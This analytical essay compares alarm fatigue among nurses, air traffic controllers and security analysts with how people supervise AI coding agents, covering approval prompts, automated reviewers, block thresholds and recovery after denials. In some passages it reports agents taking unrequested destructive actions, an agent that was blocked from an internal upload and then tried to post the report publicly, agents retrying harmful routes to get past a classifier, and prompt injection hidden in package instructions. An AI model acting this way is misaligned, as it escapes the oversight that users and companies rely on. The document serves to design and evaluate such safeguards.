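Monitors in intensive care sound far more often than prescribing software does. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms a day, or about 40 an hour. In the same research, 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false, while another study the paper cites found that only 16.9% properly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap, since a monitor can correctly detect a drop in blood oxygen that lasts a few seconds and needs no treatment.

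The best-known field test of the cry-wolf effect among nurses is a 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward needed no action. When an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, nurses took longer to respond the more unnecessary alarms the patient had set off in the previous two hours.

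That pattern is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but the study was observational, so the delays may have other causes. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier than usual, or may already know why the monitor keeps sounding. Bonafide and colleagues described alarm fatigue as a possible explanation and called for research on workload and other factors. Some delay is also reasonable when 99% of alarms need no action, as long as the nurse can recognize the other 1%.

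Other hospital studies record how nurses respond to alarms but don't show that false alarms cause those responses. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of intensive care alarms before they received a training manual and to 46.9% afterwards. The other responses included delays, silencing an alarm and switching it off without looking for the cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from devices patients wear, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects. Some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off because nurses had previously found them exhausting.

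### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft will soon be closer together than the rules allow. Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions, so in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in the records of centers that control aircraft between airports.

Researchers examined radar tracks around 495 alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how long the change took. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across the air traffic control centers. If false alerts made controllers careless, the centers with the highest rates should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

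Air traffic control centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that any of the additional unanswered alerts were true. Controllers at these centers did not respond more slowly, either. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. An earlier version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered 497 alerts at five centers and found that 47% were false. It also found that centers with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

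This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect at these centers. But five centers are few to compare, and they may differ in traffic, staffing and airspace as well as in their false alerts, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. When a conflict was hard to picture from the aircraft's paths, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. That result is less reassuring, because people most need a reliable alert in those conflicts.

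The US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned a study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), matched alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to one another. Controllers gave no response to 62% of 231 conflict alerts at the centers that handle traffic between airports, and to 44% of 376 conflict alerts closer to airports.

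Controllers were often right not to respond. About half of the aircraft in the first group were in a special category, such as military flights in reserved airspace, and their movements had often been arranged in advance. When controllers did respond, they had contacted 67% of the aircraft before the alert appeared. If their first action came after the alert, they typically waited 78 seconds before warning a pilot about other traffic. This delay probably means that they watched the situation develop and acted when they had to, although in a laboratory it would look like a severe cry-wolf effect.

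None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the full sample led to an operational error, the agency's term for letting aircraft get too close. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, or about one in 500 alerts, so the study can't rule out the rare failures that prompted it.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, nearly twice the share that Wickens and colleagues classed as false, but the two groups counted different things. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, distinguish a false alarm, which sounds when nothing has crossed the threshold, from a nuisance alarm, which correctly detects a situation that needs no response. The higher estimate includes alerts about conflicts the controller had already dealt with.

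Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, while Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Allendoerfer's group drew on research in other fields to argue that nuisance alerts dull controllers' responses, and said its own data didn't show the effect on performance. The radar study is therefore the stronger evidence on whether controllers miss true alerts, but it doesn't measure how much false alerts distract them.

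### When nearly every conflict alert is false

Later work suggests that false alerts burden controllers even when no accident follows. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false. In 229 cases, two sensors gave different positions for the same aircraft, and the software displayed it as two aircraft and warned that they were about to collide.

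The researchers then surveyed 26 controllers, of whom 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts weakened their awareness of the traffic. Even at this error rate, 73% said they usually analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, while the other 27% said they simply suppressed it. These are self-reports, and two true alerts are too few to test them. The controllers also had other, more accurate tools that warned them of conflicts earlier, which may be why no incident occurred.

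Sometimes managers or technicians turn off an alert for everyone. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) gives examples. One European approach unit turned off its conflict alert because technicians couldn't adjust it to the distances that apply near an airport. A South American service silenced an alarm that sounded like a telephone and would have rung all day. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which published the paper, wants to forbid deactivation outside maintenance and similar cases, but it also wants each unit to adjust its alerts to local traffic. A study of individual controllers would miss this response to false alerts, because controllers can't ignore an alert that has already been turned off.

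### Security operations

Security analysts who watch company networks for attacks mostly receive alarms about harmless events. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most alarms to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected the behavior it was looking for, but the behavior was legitimate in that organization. For instance, an administrator who scans the company's own network may look just like an intruder.

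Benign triggers resemble the nuisance alerts in air traffic control, and people who count them as false will report a much higher error rate than people who don't. The 99% in the title is not a measured false positive rate, and interviews can't show how often analysts overlook a true alarm. But Axelsson's calculations about rare intrusions make the complaint about false alarms believable.

### Why controllers differ from doctors and analysts

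Most of the controllers in West Africa said they still checked alerts that were almost always false, while doctors in New York rejected nearly every drug alert they received. The share of false alerts doesn't explain this contrast by itself, and four other differences probably matter more.

The most important difference is what people can see without the alert. Controllers follow the same aircraft on the same display and constantly look for conflicts, so the alert is a second check on their work. If they have usually acted before the alert, their response can hardly depend on how much they trust it, which limits what the radar study can prove. A security analyst may have no other sign of an intrusion. Doctors are in between, since they know the patient but can't remember every pair of drugs that interact.

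Checking an alert also takes much more work in some jobs than in others. A controller can often judge a conflict from the positions and altitudes already on the screen. A nurse may have to leave one patient to look at another, and an analyst may have to search through logs from several systems. In Schuler's review of laboratory studies, people ignored far fewer alarms when they had a way to check them.

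A third difference is the number of alerts. The clinicians in New York typically received around 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders a year. The West African system produced about one conflict alert a day for the whole airspace, and Sanford Health's gene alerts appeared about ten times a week across the organization. Doctors may have paid attention to the gene alerts partly because they were rare, but the default that removed the drug could also explain it.

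Finally, controllers and doctors face different consequences for missing a real danger. If two aircraft come too close, the agency records an error and can trace it to a controller. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers hesitated even to suppress nuisance alerts because they feared blame if something then went wrong. When a doctor overrides a warning, the patient is usually unharmed, and any harm may have several possible causes.

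None of these studies varied one of the four factors while holding the others constant, so the relative importance of the factors is a matter of judgment. The professions also differ in training and in the kind of people they attract. In New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, although both groups worked in the same organization and used the same software.

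A programmer who leaves a coding agent in auto mode is more like the security analyst than the controller, because they aren't watching each command. But a gate's block, unlike a drug alert, stays in force if the user ignores it, so the hospital evidence applies mainly to gates that users can override with a quick click, where a habit of dismissing warnings would let harmful actions through.

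## What happens to human review when almost every request is safe?

People who approve a coding agent's actions by hand see nearly all safe requests, and many approve by habit. In a test for Anthropic, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but if it is rarely wrong, its users may stop checking what it lets through.

A manual approval prompt works like an alarm about one action, and it is a false alarm if that action is harmless. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 actions were harmful. If every action produced a prompt, 99.8% of the prompts would be false alarms, an even higher share than among the West African conflict alerts.

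### How users handle approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March figures. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch harmful actions. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.8% of all actions, so users who reject 3% are rejecting about 15 times as many as they need to. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task, and the rejected 3% may not include the harmful actions.

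The contrast with plans is also weaker than it looks. Users have opinions about how to do a task, and they often reject a plan to ask for changes. Plans also give them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that abstract plans and previews of file changes carry the most information of any approval request, while most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

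In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, a very high approval rate could still leave them reasonably protected, though people probably overstate how carefully they read.

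Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with almost no protection from prompts could be 48% or about 24%. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

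OpenAI saw the same behavior. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users of Codex switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or write overly broad rules like the ones for Python described earlier. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Other users approve commands they don't fully understand because they are tired, lack the expertise, or both. Similarly, Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that users of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

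Sometimes these shortcuts lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the command's effect clear. Because the paper examined only reports of mishandled files, these counts don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

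*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make oversight worse. A reviewer who sees five requests may read each one, but a reviewer who sees 300 may approve the unsafe one without reading it. Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear out a human reviewer.

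### A test with one dangerous command

To test whether people catch harmful requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

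The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's totals give the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review as a second check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

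Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also doesn't explain all of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have recognized the danger, or may never have read the prompts.

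The setting could also have made the testers careless, because nothing of their own was at risk. A programmer working on a live customer database would have more reason to read the requests. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and the test used clearly dangerous commands, which favors a classifier with explicit rules against them. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

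An independent experiment found that people can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who reviewed every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

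| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted requests | one per session | 7 of 18 |
| Form of the request | permission prompt in a coding tool | plain-language description |
| Unwanted requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Yan's participants approved only about 73% of all requests, so refusals were common. They also had little time to get tired, since the whole study took about 11 minutes. Some actions were more objectionable than others. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only a fifth approved a public post about the trip. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. People can judge a short series of understandable requests fairly well, but requests from a coding agent are usually not like that.

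Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people answer more carefully. A second group set rules in advance and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the manual group, though the comparison is rough because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. For a third group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven unwanted ones to the users. The protection this gave them depended on their own answers, and they still approved 46.1% of those actions.

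The 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed in Anthropic's test still matters, especially if people give an unattended agent more to do. At the study's rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before as many got through as with manual approval. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which suggests a much smaller increase in activity. The margin shrinks if people usually catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught. If they catch 60%, it is less than four times.

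Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepted the main conclusion that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but pointed to the remaining 11%. He worried less about accidental damage than about prompt injection, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but the program behind it steals the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

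Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if reviewers read those few requests much more carefully than the testers read theirs.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

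Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This is closer to real work than the testers' study, but the percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. If the safety systems flag the two modes differently, the same gap could appear with no difference in harm, as in these invented numbers.

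| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, a session can be flagged just for an attempt that auto mode blocked. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to publish the numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode.

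Users also chose their mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice will use manual approval for production systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach a severity of 7. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. If auto mode sessions run longer, they have more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison the other way. The comparison fits the testers' results, but it doesn't establish how much harm auto mode prevents.

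### When the reviewer is usually right

Users have less reason to switch off an automated reviewer that produces few false positives. But if it also rarely misses a problem, they have less reason to check its approvals. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system too little because they expect it to work. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

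In *Automation*, Skitka reports a classic test of both errors with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

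| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six with no announcement | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | no aid |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave no alert, students who had it missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall than students without the aid because it was right most of the time.

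On average, these students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their behavior showed that they still relied on it too much, although a questionnaire would have suggested that they trusted it too little.

By contrast, in Dixon's experiment, students whose aid missed most failures overlooked only 5% of those it missed. The tasks and instructions differed, but the results are consistent with people watching less closely when misses are rare.

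In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that simple remedies had little effect. A second crew member didn't significantly reduce either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help either, nor did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the number of events they missed. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone is mainly exposed to missed events.

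Experts are susceptible too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with an AI's predictions. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the percentage above or below 25%, a threshold used for a genetic test.

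In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right without it switched to the wrong side of the threshold after a wrong prediction. In 29, a correct prediction led an expert to fix a mistake. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, but it reduced the average size of the experts' errors. Harmful switches were no more frequent under a ten-second time limit, but the estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4.

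The 7% may understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because experts sometimes change their judgment when they repeat such an estimate without help. The study shows that experts can give up a correct judgment, but about half of the AI's predictions had substantial errors, so it doesn't show whether experts do this more often when a system is nearly always right.

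Some complacency about an approval gate is reasonable. In the earlier example, the reviewer approved 9,943 actions, about three of which were harmful. A user who checked every approval would read about 3,300 actions for each harmful one, which would take about nine hours at ten seconds per action. If the reviewer missed a tenth as many harmful actions, finding each one would take about 90 hours, and few people would keep reading.

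A better reviewer can still leave its users safer even if they stop checking. If it misses a share *m* of harmful actions and the user catches a share *c* of those, the share that gets through is:

*m* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an automated reviewer misses 17% of unsafe requests and a watchful user catches half of those, so 8.5% get through. If the company cuts the miss rate to 5% and the user stops checking, 5% get through. But if the company cuts it only to 10% and the user stops checking, 10% get through, which is more than before. When errors are rare, people are unlikely to ignore or bypass the reviewer, but they may also fail to notice the mistakes it still makes.

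### What would show over-trust?

Ordinary usage data can't show whether people trust a reviewer too much, because a user who sensibly leaves a good reviewer alone and one who would never notice its mistakes both intervene rarely. Overtrust can be measured by comparing how often users catch the reviewer's false approvals with how often people without a reviewer catch the same actions. In Skitka's experiment, having the aid reduced the share that students caught from 97% to 59%.

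A company could measure over-trust in a coding agent's reviewer by repeating the testers' study with the reviewer switched on. It would stage a harmless action that looks dangerous, let the reviewer appear to approve it, and record whether the user noticed it during the session or in the finished work. If users were coming to over-trust the reviewer, they would notice a smaller share of these actions as they gained experience with it. If Anthropic's 13.6% is typical of manual approval, people are already not very vigilant at the prompt, so their vigilance could fall further in the other ways they supervise agents, such as following the work as it happens and reading the result.

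Some evidence suggests that experienced users rely more on these other methods. An Anthropic usage study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. This looks more like a change in how people supervise than like blind trust, but an interruption may only mean that the agent was doing the task badly. Stronger evidence would be that users interrupted more often when the agent was about to do harm.

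Companies can also look at what happens after people review less. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's team tries to find the minimum human review time that doesn't increase reverts (changes that someone later undoes) or incidents. A rise in either would suggest that the team had cut review too far. But both measures count only problems that somebody notices, and serious ones are rare. If one change in 1,000 caused an incident, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 23,500 changes before the cut and as many after it. A small team could therefore rely too heavily on its automated reviewer for a long time before the problem showed up in its incident count.

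## How can a reviewer be kept at an error rate people accept?

A company can make false blocks rarer or less disruptive. Raising the threshold for blocking makes them rarer but lets more harmful actions through, whereas better information and clearer rules can reduce both kinds of error. How much a false block disrupts work depends mainly on whether the agent can continue without a person's help.

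### Setting the threshold

Many reviewers give each action a score, and the company chooses the score above which they block. If the score were an accurate probability of harm, the company could use the earlier formula for a gate, *c* ÷ (*h* + *c*), where *c* is the cost of a false block and *h* the harm that a correct block prevents. Scores are rarely that accurate, so it is safer to compare two settings by their measured error rates. Suppose a more lenient setting lowers the false positive rate by Δ*f* and raises the miss rate by Δ*m*. With a base rate of *b*, it is worth choosing when:

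(1 − *b*) × Δ*f* × *c* > *b* × Δ*m* × *h*

The two stages of Anthropic's classifier show how reducing false positives can increase the number of harmful actions missed. The table applies the stages' published error rates to the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Harmful actions approved | 1.3 | 3.4 |

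The reasoning stage removes about 808 false blocks but lets through about two more harmful actions, or one for every 390 false blocks avoided. If each false block wastes a minute, the stage is worthwhile as long as the average missed action does less than six and a half hours of damage. If 200 of the actions were harmful instead of 20, that limit would fall to about 38 minutes. Both limits could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the miss rates come from only 52 actions.

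A threshold that suits a hard test set can be far too strict for ordinary work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assigns a penalty of 1 for asking a person needlessly, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing a catastrophe. On its 125 test actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. If 20 of 10,000 actions were catastrophic and the rest harmless, approving everything would give a total penalty of 1,000, while sending everything to a person would give about 10,000.

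### Telling the reviewer what to trust

A reviewer with no information about which servers belong to the company can mistake a routine upload for a leak. In Claude Code, an administrator can list trusted systems in plain language. Anthropic recommends starting with the company's code-hosting accounts and main internal services, which it says removes the most common false positives. It suggests adding internet domains and cloud storage next, and other systems as blocks occur.

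These settings need protection too. Claude Code ignores trust lists stored inside a project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise list an attacker's server as trusted. Listing a server as trusted only permits sending data to it, and the rules against deleting things there still apply.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a similar list for network access, which automatically allows OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page and blocks pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site. If too many routine requests go to review, OpenAI recommends that Codex users change the sandbox first, for example by allowing one extra folder or an exact command such as `cargo test`.

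Exempting safe commands from review can make the false positive rate look worse, even when users see fewer false blocks. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 40 of 10,000 good actions, and the company exempts 5,000 easy ones that accounted for five of those blocks. Users see 35 false blocks instead of 40, but the rate among reviewed good actions rises from 0.4% to 0.7%.

Stating clear limits in the request helps the agent as well as the reviewer. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each of their 128 maintenance requests stating which objects the agent could change, then reran the tasks. None of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The reviewers' false positive rates fell to about 6% for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and zero for Qwen Code. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These gains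 are again a best case, because the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key.

### Repairing or withdrawing noisy checks

When a reviewer checks every action against many rules, small error rates add up. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. One of them, Jev 1.14, checked actions against 23 rules and flagged a violation in 2.49% of the rule checks where there was none. It flagged 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%) under at least one rule. If errors were independent across the 23 rules, keeping the share of harmless actions flagged to 0.4% would require each rule to be wrong on only about one in 5,700.

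Each rule began as a one-sentence definition. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, false interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8%, and the share of rule violations that Jev detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On 60 harmless actions from new scenarios, false interruptions fell from 15 to 4. The examples didn't help every model this much, and one of the 23 interrupted more harmless actions in the new scenarios.

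Beno's company makes a product of this kind, and all the test actions were synthetic. The answer key was also based on the fuller boundaries, so some of the earlier "errors" may have been reasonable readings of a vague definition. Because a reviewer can't apply an unwritten boundary, the result is still useful to a company writing its own rules.

A company can find its worst rules by counting the false blocks each one causes. Claude Code makes this easier because the reason it gives for a block usually includes the rule's name, such as "Data Exfiltration". If one rule caused 20 of the 40 false blocks in the earlier example and only one of the 17 correct ones, withdrawing it would halve the false positive rate and let through one more harmful action. Google similarly disables checks that exceed its 10% limit. If the extra harmful action could be a disaster, a company should try rewriting the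 rule before withdrawing it.

Better evidence can also reduce errors. When Wu and colleagues showed their approver the effects of running each command in a disposable copy, false blocks nearly disappeared, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. When a model only predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. Running the command added about half a second to each approval and 1.5 seconds to each block. The method works less well for commands that act on outside systems, because restoring the copy can't undo a message that has already reached another server.

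### Denial with a way forward

If a false block ends the session, even a low error rate is hard to live with. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 300 reviewed good actions will have about 1.2 false blocks on average. If errors are independent, the chance of having none is:

(1 − 0.004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

If a false block ended the session, 70% of sessions would end early. Claude Code and Codex instead return the denial to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. If agents recover from half of their false blocks, sessions average about 0.6 interruptions, and 55% of sessions have none.

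| 300 good actions, false positive rate of 0.4% | Every false block ends the session | Agent recovers from half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false blocks | 1.2 if the session could continue | 1.2 |
| Expected interruptions | 0.7, since the first one ends it | 0.6 |
| Sessions without an interruption | 30% | 55% |

OpenAI's recovery figure covers all denials, including correct ones. The recovery rate after false blocks could be lower, because an agent that tried the right command may have no alternative, while one that tried something reckless often has a safer option.

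Wu and colleagues describe a case where an agent recovered from a blocked action. The user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool. The tool would also have overwritten a source file, so the approver blocked it and explained why. The agent then finished the job by copying the files to their destination itself, which left the source file intact.

Looking for another route can also lead an agent to do something riskier. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt. To prevent this kind of behavior, OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround after a denial, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

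The reason given to the agent has to distinguish a judgment from a technical failure. If Codex's reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Claude Code also uses a separate message when its classifier returns no usable verdict. Without this distinction, an agent might abandon a good plan because of a network fault.

A clear reason for a denial also helps the user choose a remedy. In Claude Code, a user can add a destination to the trusted list, write a rule that allows a routine command, or approve a single action in the next message. According to Anthropic, though, "you can force-push" is not enough to approve the action, because the user must also name the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. Codex lets the user approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

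### When control returns to a person

Claude Code and Codex both limit how long an agent can keep trying after its actions are blocked. Claude Code pauses auto mode after a fixed limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes it once the user approves the blocked action. Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would occur in only about one in 50,000 sessions of 300 actions. But an agent often responds to a block with a similar command. If the command after each block had a 50% chance of being blocked too, about a quarter of these sessions would reach the limit. The limit therefore mostly catches agents that persist after being blocked and reviewers that have misunderstood a project, and a person should look at both.

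In March 2026, Anthropic's design was for Claude Code to end the run if it needed to ask a person and nobody was present. According to its current documentation, when a non-interactive run has no other way to get approval, Claude keeps working without taking the blocked action.

The newer behavior keeps a few false blocks from ending an overnight job, but it also gives a determined agent more attempts. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that tried five harmful routes would have a 61% chance of getting at least one approved. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that catches one harmful route will often catch a similar one. Still, a company that runs agents overnight should consider adding its own limit, such as ending a run after repeated attempts at the same kind of dangerous action.

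### Graded alerts

A reviewer could also flag uncertain actions instead of only approving or blocking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists one product, Cursor, that lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require further approval or deny it.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether such grades help. In two experiments, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a two-level alert in some sessions and a three-level alert in others. The middle level covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, close to the three-mile limit for a conflict. Adding it brought no overall benefit. In the first experiment, the pilots' tracking error was 282 with three levels and 265 with two. In the second, the three-level alert made conflict detection worse when tracking was difficult.

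Earlier studies were more favorable to graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which graded alerts improved responses when the other task was hard. They also cite a 2002 study by St. John and Manes in which graded alerts made a visual search more accurate, though the participants had no second task. Each of the experiments with pilots had only 12 participants, so the safest conclusion is that graded alerts sometimes help, and that a company should test them on its own users.

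For an approval gate, the middle grade also has to be rare. If the gate asked the user about every action that Anthropic's fast filter flags and its reasoning stage then approves, a session of 300 good actions would produce about 24 prompts at the published rates. Only about one prompt in 390 would concern a harmful action. Users would probably start approving these prompts by habit too.

Prompts might be more useful if they stated an action's consequences instead of its level of risk. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can reverse the action, and how. That would help users save their attention for the few actions they can't undo.

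### Rolling out in stages

A company can introduce a new reviewer in stages. Auto mode reached Anthropic's Team customers first, and Enterprise administrators had extra time to review it before it became their default. OpenAI used Auto-review on its own employees' work before releasing it.

Neither company's published account gives an error rate at which it would have stopped the rollout. A company aiming for a false positive rate of 0.4% could use rules like these.

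| Stage | What to measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Verdicts on 10,000 good actions that users still approve themselves | The reviewer would have blocked more than 52 |
| Small group | Interruptions caused by false blocks | There is more than one per 300 good actions |
| Default | Weekly false positive rate, and how many users turn off all checks | Either rises by more than a quarter in a week |

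If errors are independent, a reviewer with a true error rate of 0.4% would fail the first test about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.6% would fail about five times in six. Errors that cluster in a few projects would make the test less reliable, so the trial should include many projects and users.

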